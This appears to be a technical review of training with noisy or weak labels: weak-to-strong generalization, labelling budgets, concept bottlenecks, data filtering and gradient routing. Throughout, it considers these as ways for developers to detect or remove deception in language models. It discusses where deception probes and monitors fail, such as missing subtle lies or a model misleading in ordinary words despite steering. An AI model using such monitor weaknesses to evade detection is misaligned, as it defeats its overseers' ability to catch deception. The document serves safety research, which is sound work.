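Fine-tuning on bad labels changes the model itself, whereas a probe trained on them can be discarded without affecting the model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on flipped labels made probes less accurate at reading the task from a model's layers, with the largest drop for sentiment. The early layers changed little.

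Fine-tuning can still produce a model that is more accurate than its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovers:

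(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model is right 70% of the time, the student is right 80% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

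The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that in many cases a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them.

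With more training, the student copied more of the supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. With unlimited data, a student trained to match the weak labels should learn to reproduce them exactly, including the errors, and be no more accurate than the supervisor. More data does help when the errors are random, because they average out.

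Correct labels are useful here even if the student never trains on them. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy was highest recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the weak labels to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because nobody has correct labels in the situation they want to imitate. But a developer who has a trusted set of labels can use it to decide when to stop training.

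They also tried to reduce the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Mallen and Belrose later found that the term didn't help Llama-3 8B, and they report that a 2024 follow-up by Scherlis and colleagues found much the same. Burns and colleagues' smaller students did slightly worse with it, so it may help only when the student is far more capable than the supervisor. For deception, the term could also strengthen the wrong concept if the model is more confident about which statements are false than about which are meant to mislead.

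There are two main explanations for why students surpass their supervisors, and both may be right. The first is that weak labels pick out knowledge the student already has. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that Burns and colleagues saw the effect even when they trained only a linear probe and left the student's representations fixed. The second is that the student and supervisor know different things, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. This could explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 75% after training on labels that are 70% accurate. If so, a labelling model that differs from the student should be more useful than an equally accurate one that resembles it.

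Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the problem look easier than it will be. Their student models had learned from text written by people who could do the tasks well. Future models may also have a clear representation of how people judge things, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors were.

### More labels or better labels

Mallen and Belrose treated this as a budgeting problem. They priced a careful label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. The dollars are only units, since a careful label for a difficult task could cost far more. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced the weak labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on weak labels and then on careful ones, and searched for the best mixture at each budget.

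They describe three regimes, which depend on the labeling budget. With a small budget, the developer can't afford enough careful labels to make a difference and should buy only weak ones. With a large budget, careful labels alone can bring the model close to its best performance, and buying weak ones wastes money. With a budget in between, a mixture is best, with many weak labels to bring the model most of the way and some careful ones to correct it.

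The next table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tasks, with the share of weak labels in brackets. One variation puts two labelled examples into every prompt. The other, uncertainty sampling, assigns the careful labels to the examples where the model's predictions are least certain after the first stage.

| Budget | Fine-tuning in two stages | With two examples in the prompt | With uncertainty sampling |
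|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% (all weak) | 63% (all weak) | 60% (all weak) |
| $65 | 70% (all weak) | 75% (all weak) | 70% (all weak) |
| $257 | 77% (90% weak) | 77% (90% weak) | 79% (90% weak) |
| $1,025 | 82% (30% weak) | 84% (30% weak) | 82% (90% weak) |
| $4,097 | 87% (none weak) | 88% (none weak) | 87% (none weak) |

A $5 budget was too small for fine-tuning, but putting weakly labelled examples in the prompt gave 58% accuracy. Most of these accuracies varied by one to three percentage points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

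A budget of $257 would buy 257 careful labels at $1 each or 2,570 weak ones at 10 cents each. In the best mixture, nine labels in ten are weak, so the budget buys about 135 careful labels and 1,220 weak ones, with the money split almost evenly between them. At $1,025, a weak share of 30% means about 980 careful labels and 420 weak ones, and the weak ones take only 4% of the money. In each case, some of the labels must be used for validation, which Mallen and Belrose count as part of the budget.

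If the weak labels were 80% accurate and their errors random, then by the formula for random errors each would be worth 0.36 of a correct label. Each costs a tenth as much, so weak labels would be the better purchase at every budget. In the experiment, however, they stopped being worthwhile somewhere between $1,025 and $4,097. The most likely reason is that the small model's errors follow patterns that the larger model learns, so beyond some point more weak labels teach it little except those errors.

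The best choice of labels also depends on their price. When weak labels cost $0.50 each, Mallen and Belrose found that careful labels alone were best for budgets of $1,025 and above, whichever fine-tuning method they used. Model size matters too, because fewer but better labels suit larger models. On a broad test of academic knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 careful labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but didn't do so reliably for the 8B version.

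These budgets leave out the large cost of labelling the data used to train the small model, which produced the weak labels. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 correctly labelled examples, which would have cost $8,000 at their own price. Omitting this cost is reasonable in an experiment where the small model stands in for a cheap annotator. But a developer who has to train such a labeller should include it, and at these prices would do better to train the larger model directly on the careful labels.

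### How closely these tasks resemble deception

MASK is the only task here whose labels record whether a model contradicted its own belief. Its results are encouraging for a developer with few positive examples, but they come from one layer of one model and from prompts that openly push the model to lie. They don't show whether such probes still work under changed conditions.

The datasets on hate speech, toxicity and ethics are fairly close to harmfulness, at least where the wording makes the harm plain, but they don't test for harm that only a specialist would recognise. Reward modelling, where weak labels recovered the least, resembles harmfulness in another way, because its labels record contested human preferences about a model's answers.

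Spam and fake news involve deception by a human writer, but a probe can often recognise them by their subject. On Kantamneni and colleagues' fake-news dataset, the ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.000 and a single autoencoder feature reached 0.968. The feature's automatically generated description was "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations". Both the probe and the feature might miss calm, well-written fake news.

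Mallen and Belrose's three tasks test common sense, including how people behave towards one another. This may overlap with recognising motives, but a model can do the tasks without representing any intention of its own. A developer can learn almost nothing about deception from tests of grammar or chess. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that pretraining text covers most benchmark tasks well, and that none of their tests could measure accuracy above 99%, a level that a monitor for rare deception might need.

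A developer can check whether deception behaves like these easier concepts by fitting probes to 50, 100, 200 and 400 checked labels and measuring the AUC on other checked answers. If the AUC is high at 100 labels and then levels off, the model probably already had a usable representation of deception, and cheap labels with random errors should be enough to find it. If the AUC is still climbing at 400, the probe needs more labels or the concept isn't a single direction at that layer. If the AUC stays low throughout, the model may have little usable representation of deception.

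## Building labelled concepts into a model

A concept bottleneck, unlike a probe, makes the labelled concepts part of the model's computation, so wrong labels can damage both the model's output and the explanation of it.

### From concepts to an output

The developer's bottleneck for deciding whether to release an answer could work as follows:

1. A large network, the concept predictor, estimates the probability of each concept. For a villain's speech in a story, it might give nearly 1 for "asserts something false", 0 for "withholds a fact the user needs" and 1 for "is clearly fiction".
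2. The output layer multiplies each probability by a learned weight and adds the results. With weights of 3, 2 and −4, the total is 3 − 4 = −1.
3. The system holds back the answer if the total is above 1, so it releases this one.
4. A reviewer can see how much each concept contributed, correct any that are wrong, and have the total recalculated.

Wrong labels for fiction can affect both the concept predictor and the output layer. If the predictor fails to recognise fiction, the total is 3 and the system holds back a harmless story. The explanation is wrong too, but a reviewer can fix both the decision and the explanation by correcting the concept. Wrong labels also make the concept less predictive of the right decision during training, so the output layer may learn a weight of −1 instead of −4. The total is then 2 even after the reviewer marks the speech as fiction, so the system still holds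 back the story.

The explanation can also be wrong when the output is right. The system might hold back a fraudulent invoice because it predicts that the invoice omits a fact, when the invoice actually gives a false total.

### Birds and animals with flipped labels

Park and colleagues measured this damage on two collections of photographs, CUB and AwA2. CUB has 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as "grey back", and AwA2 has 50 kinds of animal. An image network predicted the concepts, and a single linear layer predicted the species from them. The researchers flipped each concept label independently with the same probability, and changed species labels at the same rate. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as both kinds of error together.

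| | CUB, no flips | CUB, 20% | CUB, 40% | AwA2, no flips | AwA2, 20% | AwA2, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |
| Concepts correct | 96.5% | 91.6% | 85.4% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| Concept alignment | 84.3% | 71.8% | 58.4% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 68.5% |

Concept alignment measures how closely groupings in the network's internal representations match the true concepts. On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 51 points. On AwA2, flipping 30% lowered accuracy by only 9.4 points.

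Park and colleagues then corrected every concept by hand. For a model trained without label noise, this raised species accuracy on CUB to 99.8%. In the usual version of CUB, all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so a complete list almost identifies the bird. When 40% of the training labels were flipped, accuracy after correction was only 53.1%, lower than the cleanly trained model's accuracy without corrections. The output layer had learned the wrong weights, as in the fiction example. For Le Conte's sparrow, the most influential concepts largely kept their order at 20% noise. At 40%, "grey back" had almost no weight left and "orange upper tail" had a negative weight.

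Training on noisy labels also made the models more sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. When a few corrections were wrong, these models lost much more accuracy than a cleanly trained model, which lost little.

### Why random errors cost so much here

A concept's direction can survive 40% random flips, as described earlier, but only with a lot of data. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, or 30 per species. For a concept present in 10% of them, the sample-size formula for random errors implies that 6,000 labels with 40% flipped are about as informative as 90 correct ones, of which only about nine would show the concept. With 20% flipped, they would be about as informative as 1,000 correct ones. This fits the collapse in accuracy on CUB between 20% and 40%. The formula is only a rough guide, though, because it describes a difference of averages and not a whole network, which can also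 memorise wrong labels. Accuracy fell much less on AwA2, which has about 37,000 photographs of far fewer classes.

Small errors also add up. A concept accuracy of 96.5% means about 4 wrong concepts per bird, and 85.4% means about 16. Many bird species differ in only a few features, so 16 errors can easily make one species look like another.

But the number of errors can't be the whole explanation. Even without flipped labels, the AwA2 model got more than a fifth of its concepts wrong, or about 18 per image with AwA2's usual 85 concepts. It still named the animal correctly 86.5% of the time. AwA2's classes are fewer and less alike. The output layer can also learn to use a consistent mistake to recognise zebras if the concept predictor makes it on every zebra.

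It matters more which concepts are wrong. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if noise reduces its accuracy by more than the average amount. Of the 112 CUB concepts, 26 (about 23%) are susceptible. At 40% noise, the network was right about these only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others, so nearly all of the 16 errors were on susceptible concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the output were all susceptible.

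### Rare concepts or ambiguous ones

An accuracy of 39.6% on yes-or-no concepts is worse than guessing. The rarity of the concepts could explain this. If a concept is present in 10% of photographs and 40% of the labels are flipped, 6% of photographs are correctly labelled "present" and 36% are wrongly labelled "present", so only about 14% of the "present" labels are correct. A network that has learned little about the concept will give every photograph a probability of about 42% and therefore always answer "absent". That is right for most birds but wrong for every bird that has the feature. If the researchers identified susceptible concepts separately for each species, as they did for the sparrow, the susceptible group may consist largely of features that the species has.

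Park and colleagues also point to rarity as a cause. They show that noise makes common and rare concepts appear about equally often in the labels, and argue that this weakens the signal for rare but informative ones. They suggest that susceptible concepts are probably more ambiguous too, but the evidence they give is about frequency. They flipped the labels for all concepts at the same rate, whereas real annotators would probably mislabel ambiguous concepts more often than clear ones.

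CUB's original annotators recorded how certain they were about each feature, so a researcher could check whether, among equally common concepts, those the annotators were less sure about lost more accuracy. Without such a test, rarity is a better-supported explanation for the loss than ambiguity. Developers need to know which is responsible because a clearer rubric would help with an ambiguous concept, while a rare one needs more examples or fewer false positives.

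### Training and correcting a noisy bottleneck

One remedy is sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. If *w* stands for the parameters and *L* for the loss, it tries to find

the *w* that minimises the largest value of *L*(*w* + *ε*), for all changes *ε* of length at most *r*.

In each training step, the method moves the parameters a distance *r* in the direction that increases the loss fastest and calculates the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Park and colleagues extend an earlier analysis in which the method acts like a penalty on large activations and final-layer weights.

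The gains were modest. With 20% of the labels flipped, species accuracy on CUB rose from 50.3% to 54.2%, and with 40% flipped it rose from 4.0% to 5.0%. On AwA2 with 40% flipped, it rose from 41.9% to 46.5%. But the method also raised accuracy on CUB from 74.3% to 79.0% when no labels were flipped, so much of the benefit may be unrelated to label noise. On three newer bottleneck designs, the gains ranged from 0 to 3.7 points.

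A developer can also have reviewers correct the concepts the network is least certain about, those with probabilities closest to 50%. The table shows species accuracy on CUB after ordinary training, by the number of concepts a reviewer corrects per photograph.

| Concepts corrected | 20% flipped, chosen at random | 20% flipped, least certain | 40% flipped, chosen at random | 40% flipped, least certain |
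|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 71.2% | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 82.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

Combining ten such corrections with sharpness-aware minimization gave 85.1% at 20% noise and 12.4% at 40%. A reviewer can therefore more than make up for the label errors at 20% noise, but at 40% the output layer is too badly damaged. Uncertainty is also a poorer guide at 40%, because a network that has correctly learned the noisy labels gives every concept a probability between 40% and 60%.

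These corrections require someone to know the correct labels for five or ten concepts on every example. A person can do this for the colour of a bird's back, but a reviewer often can't tell from a model's answer whether the model believed what it said.

The third remedy changes the loss. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. The adapted loss assumes only that a label is better than the network's guess, not that it is correct. During training, the network draws a yes or no for each concept at random, using its predicted probabilities. If the draw matches the label, the example has no effect. If it differs, the network moves towards the label as in ordinary training.

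Suppose the network gives the labelled answer probability *p*. In ordinary training, the update is proportional to 1 − *p*. With the new loss, an update happens only when the draw differs from the label. The probability of this is also 1 − *p*, so the average update is proportional to (1 − *p*)². Penaloza and colleagues argue that these smaller updates make the network less sensitive to wrong labels.

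However, the updates from correct labels shrink too, often by more. If the network gives a correct label a probability of 90%, the average update falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If it gives a wrong label a probability of 10%, the update falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. In the earlier example of similar answers with 20% wrong labels, ordinary training settles at a probability of 80% for the correct label, and the new loss settles at 67%. The smaller updates may slow memorisation, but they don't in themselves favour correct labels over wrong ones.

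The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than this argument is. Penaloza and colleagues report that mislabelled concepts reduced performance by 25% in some cases, and that their loss consistently outperformed the usual one on three datasets, with and without added noise.

Training can turn correct labels into wrong ones. Image networks often train on random crops, and a crop can remove the tail from a photograph labelled "has tail". Similarly, if a developer splits up a long text labelled "contains a lie", the label is wrong for any piece that doesn't contain the lie.

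### Thirty-three thousand concepts in a language model

Park and colleagues expect their findings to apply to language models, but noted in 2025 that there were no established datasets of text with concept labels for testing this. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company Guide Labs describes its own attempt to label text on a very large scale. It reports that its labelling system, Atlas, uses 33,732 labels and supplied the training labels for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in concept bottleneck.

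Atlas began with 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million chunks, typically of about 150 tokens for ordinary text. A language model from Mistral wrote short tags for each chunk, describing its topic, purpose, tone and similar features. Atlas grouped 14 million different tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates to produce the list of concepts. Guide Labs then trained a smaller model, the annotator, to apply the concepts to about 11 billion chunks. Nearly all the labels describe subject matter, and only eight are in the category that Guide Labs calls alignment-relevant.

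Guide Labs reports no true-positive rate, false-positive rate or precision for these labels, and no experiment testing the effect of adding errors to them. The Mistral model that wrote the tags also rated each label's relevance to its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5. The company counts any rating of 2 or more as a success, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. Labels derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, and the annotator's labels on new chunks averaged 2.94. People who rated tags and derived labels on samples of 50 chunks gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the model's. These ratings don't measure how often a chunk lacks a label it should have.

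In a separate study, people saw a list of words typical of the chunks with a given label and rated how well different concept names fitted the list. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names make sense, but it doesn't show that Atlas applied them to the right texts.

### Labels that record only what is present

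Nobody could check every chunk for all 33,732 concepts, so Atlas's training labels are positive-only: they record concepts found in a chunk, but a missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent. Guide Labs therefore treats missing labels as unknown when it trains the annotator. One part of the loss uses only the positive labels. The other uses a standard method for positive and unlabelled data, which calculates the loss as if every chunk were a negative example, then subtracts an estimate of the unlabelled positives' contribution. The method doesn't let the result fall below zero, because a negative value would be a sign of overfitting.

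Positive-only labels also make precision hard to measure, since a correct prediction counts as a false positive if the original label was missing. Guide Labs gives this reason for not relying on precision and recall (the true-positive rate). A developer interested in a few concepts could avoid the problem by using a trusted set in which someone has also checked where each concept is absent.

In Steerling's own training, the concept loss instead counts every absent label as a 0, so any case the annotator misses becomes a wrong negative label. Suppose the annotator finds half of the deceptive chunks and labels no others as deceptive. If the misses are random, the model can still rank chunks correctly, but it learns to give even an obvious case a probability of only 50%. If the annotator instead finds the blatant lies and misses the subtle ones, the model learns to recognise only blatant lies.

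The labels also don't show where in a chunk a concept occurs. Steerling predicts a probability *k* for each concept at each token, and combines them into a probability for the chunk:

1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…(1 − *k*ₙ).

A high probability at a single token is enough to match a positive label. This may work well for cookery or tax law, but deception is harder to label because the annotator sees only one chunk at a time. A chunk of 150 tokens may contain a false statement but not the earlier passage that shows the speaker knew the truth.

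Guide Labs uses concept loss to measure whether Steerling detects the right concepts. The final loss was 0.002, but a model that detects nothing could score almost as low, because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. In the test on new chunks, the annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk. If the training data has a similar number and the loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would score about 0.0022. An AUC for each concept, measured on checked labels, would be much more informative.

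### Whether a named concept drives the output

A model might predict a concept correctly without using it to produce its answer. Steerling's design partly addresses this problem. It splits the activations before the final layer into three parts, which come from the labelled concepts, about 101,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder. The final layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts.

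A variable named "deception" may encode something more than deception, or something else, a problem known as concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. To limit leakage, the company replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones during part of the training. This ties the variables more closely to their names, but the output layer then learns directly from any wrong labels.

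By the company's measure, 87.6% of the output passes through concepts, but that includes unlabelled ones, so the share that passes through labelled concepts must be smaller.

Steering gives some evidence about what the named concepts do. Guide Labs added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's activations, one at a time, and had a language model score the resulting texts from 0 to 2.

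| | Concept present in the text | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly changed what the model wrote. It brought out the concept slightly more strongly than a prompt did, but considerably lowered the quality of the text. After pretraining, though, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs says these were less frequent concepts, similar to the rare bird features. It attributes the problem to the lack of steering during training, so it added four short phases of practice to the next stage. In these, the model trained on texts with labels for individual tokens, and the loss rewarded it for activating the added concept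 and for producing words typical of it. In a smaller comparison with and without these phases, they raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, but quality from 0.99 to 1.14.

These results show that adding a concept's direction can change the output, but they don't show that the model relies on the concept without this addition. The company adds the direction at several layers before the bottleneck, so some of the effect may pass through other concepts.

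Rewarding typical words causes a particular problem for deception. The most typical words in texts labelled as deceptive are probably ones such as "fraud" and "lie", so steering towards the concept may produce an honest text about deception. Steering away from it has the same weakness, because Guide Labs suppresses a concept partly by lowering the scores of the words most aligned with it. A model could still mislead a user in ordinary words, and the concept responsible might be one of the 101,000 that have no label.

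## Confining a concept to chosen parameters when labels are incomplete

A concept bottleneck can't stop the rest of the network from also learning about deception. A developer who wants a model without some ability could instead delete the relevant texts from the training data. Gradient routing keeps those texts and controls which parameters learn from them. Deletion and gradient routing differ most in what happens to the texts the labeller misses.

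### What a filter lets through

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 biology documents. Any training document containing at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to discard it. About 92% of the documents never reached the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two key terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

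Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted topics without hurting their performance on unrelated ones. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the models could still use the information if a prompt supplied it.

These results depended on catching nearly all the hazardous text, which meant also discarding much harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, mentioned earlier, has a precision of 44% at a true-positive rate of 98%. For every 100 hazardous documents, it would remove 98 and about 125 harmless ones. The model then trains on the two documents the classifier missed as it would on any other text. A developer who raises the threshold for discarding a document keeps more harmless text but also more hazardous text.

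### Choosing which parameters learn

The corrections that an example makes to the parameters come from an error signal passed backwards through the layers. Cloud and colleagues multiply this signal by a weight *m* at chosen points, and *m* depends on the example's label. A weight of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a negative weight reverses it. To implement this, they replace an activation *a* with

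*m*·*a* + (1 − *m*)·stop(*a*),

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but passes no signal back. The sum is always *a*, so the model's prediction for that example stays the same, but the signal to earlier parameters is *m* times its usual size.

Cloud and colleagues use this to remove abilities in three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On text labelled as the target, block or reverse the corrections to the original neurons in those layers and let the new ones learn.
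3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair any damage.

Selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues' variant, calculates all the corrections normally and then sets some of them to zero. This avoids two side effects of blocking signals at the activations, which changes the corrections that reach earlier layers and still lets the weights that carry a layer's output onwards learn from the target text. The variant reserves some neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) in every layer. It treats the three groups of examples introduced earlier as follows.

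| Training example | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | All | Reserved ones only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The examples labelled as something else prepare the network for this change. This group can be small, so the developer can treat most of the dataset as unlabelled.

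### How missed examples can end up in the right place

No mask restricts the updates from unlabelled examples of deception, so they change every parameter. The model still tends to learn from these examples mainly in the reserved parameters, rather than in those the developer keeps. This tendency is called absorption.

Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect with a very narrow label. While training a model with 303 million parameters, they confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in 13 of its 20 layers. That entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not applied the method to those words.

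A simplified network shows how absorption could work. Suppose labelled Spanish text has trained a reserved neuron to respond to Spanish with an activation of 3, while an ordinary neuron responds with 1. The output is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by a weight. Training on an unlabelled Spanish sentence changes each weight in proportion to its neuron's activation, so the reserved neuron's weight changes three times as much. Each change is then multiplied by the activation again when the output is computed, so the reserved neuron accounts for nine-tenths of the improvement, and deleting it removes that share. If both neurons had responded equally, deleting the reserved one would remove only half.

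Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They ran new sentences through the model without any masks and measured the corrections relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish sentences mostly changed the reserved parameters, and English sentences mostly changed the others.

This is only partial evidence for absorption. In the parameters outside the reserved part, English produced only slightly larger corrections than the other language. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the corrections also matters, but they didn't measure it. They had also trained this model with perfect labels, so the test shows where missed examples would produce corrections once the reserved parameters have specialised, but not whether those parameters specialise when many labels are missing from the start.

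### Removing Spanish

The most detailed test of missing labels uses the same bilingual stories. Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions, about 1.2 billion tokens in all. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They labelled a quarter of the English stories as not Spanish and left the rest unlabelled. They then moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a labeller had missed them.

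When the labeller missed even a few Spanish stories, the model's Spanish improved quickly with filtering but much more slowly with selective masking. When the labeller missed 1% of the Spanish, the masked model ended up about as bad at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter. But its English was slightly worse, roughly equal to that of the model trained with 99% of the Spanish filtered out after 80% of that model's training.

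To measure how much the missed stories taught the model, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They found the amount of Spanish that gave an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish text as the masked model. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of Spanish that the labeller missed. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from missed text just as an ordinary model does.

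When the labeller missed 20% of the Spanish, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labeller missed up to 40% of the Spanish. At 40%, the masked model learned no more from about 287 million missed tokens than an ordinary model would from 6 million.

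Leakage was lower in larger models at every share of missed examples tested, across four sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters. The number of reserved neurons stayed at 64 per layer while the total grew from 512 to 2,048. If the trend continues, a large model would tolerate more missed examples, but the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model give Spanish words far too low a probability, which a simple adjustment to its outputs would largely fix. Shilov and colleagues made this adjustment before measuring loss in their other experiments, but not before measuring leakage. A leakage of 0.7% can also mean that the model kept more than 0.7% of what it could have learned from the missed text, because a model usually learns more from its first million tokens of a language than from its hundredth million.

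### Varying both kinds of label error

Shilov and colleagues also varied the true-positive and false-positive rates together. Missed Spanish stories went into the unlabelled group, and English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish went into the target group. At most combinations with a true-positive rate below 100%, masking removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering. Its advantage was greatest at true-positive rates between 40% and 80%. The developer's labeller has a rate of 80%, at the top of that range. Masking usually had a higher loss on English, though the difference shrank as the labels got worse.

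In this experiment, the group labelled as something else was always a tenth of the English stories, chosen using the true labels, so it never contained any Spanish. A developer without true labels can't guarantee a group free of mistakes. Suppose 40,000 of the 780,000 answers labelled "not deceptive" are in fact deceptive, and the developer puts a random tenth of the 780,000 into this group and treats the rest as unlabelled. The group then contains about 4,000 deceptive answers. These update only the parameters that the developer will keep, and absorption can't help because the reserved parameters are switched off. The other 36,000 or so are in the unlabelled group, where absorption is possible. If the developer put all 780,000 answers into the first group, all 40,000 deceptive ones would update the wrong parameters.

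Spanish was also far more common in these data than deception is likely to be in ordinary text. Half of the stories were Spanish, so if a labeller had a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, 95% of the stories it put in the target group would be Spanish. If only 1% of texts showed the concept, as in the earlier example, 85% of the texts in the group wouldn't show it. The reserved parameters might then specialise in whatever those texts had in common, and deleting them would remove that instead of the concept, but the experiment doesn't test this case.

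### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues used the errors of a real labeller, Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The classifier assigned each article to one subject, and biology accounted for 3.7% of the tokens. Labelling whole articles misses some biology, because an article on medicine or chemistry may contain a good deal of it. The articles labelled as non-biology were a random tenth of those the classifier put under other subjects, so this time that group contained some biology.

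They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into a penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would need only a twentieth as much computation.

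| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | Culture, geography, history and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A high penalty is good in the first column and bad in the others. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept far more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The filters have negative penalties in the last column because they replaced the discarded articles with more training on other subjects. Masking gave up this benefit and had a penalty of 5% of the training computation. That much computation is expensive for a large model, and a developer whose filter already misses very little might reasonably decide against masking.

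The removal also held up reasonably well under further training. When a standard unlearning method was applied to a model after training, the model relearned biology after 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. In a fairer comparison, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, so that these models had no better general knowledge than the masked model. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

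A developer who wants to monitor deception rather than delete it needs the reserved parameters to represent it well, and the best settings for that differ from the best settings for deletion. In the Wikipedia model, the reserved parameters represented biology poorly: the penalty on biology was 85% even before deletion, probably because so few parameters could learn from the biology articles. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology articles update some of the shared parameters, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the removal was less thorough, with a penalty of 88% after deletion.

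### Larger models with half the labels missing

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), so that a company could switch each one on or off for different customers. With complete labels, their models closely matched models trained on filtered data at every size from 50 million parameters upwards. In larger models, switching off a module removed more of what the model had learned from training on that subject.

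They tested missing labels at only one size, 400 million parameters. They hid half of the labels and let the unlabelled text update every module and the shared parameters. For filtering, they treated unlabelled text as ordinary text. With all four modules switched off, the routed model predicted text on the four subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. The routed model was slightly worse on general text, at 96% compared with 99%.

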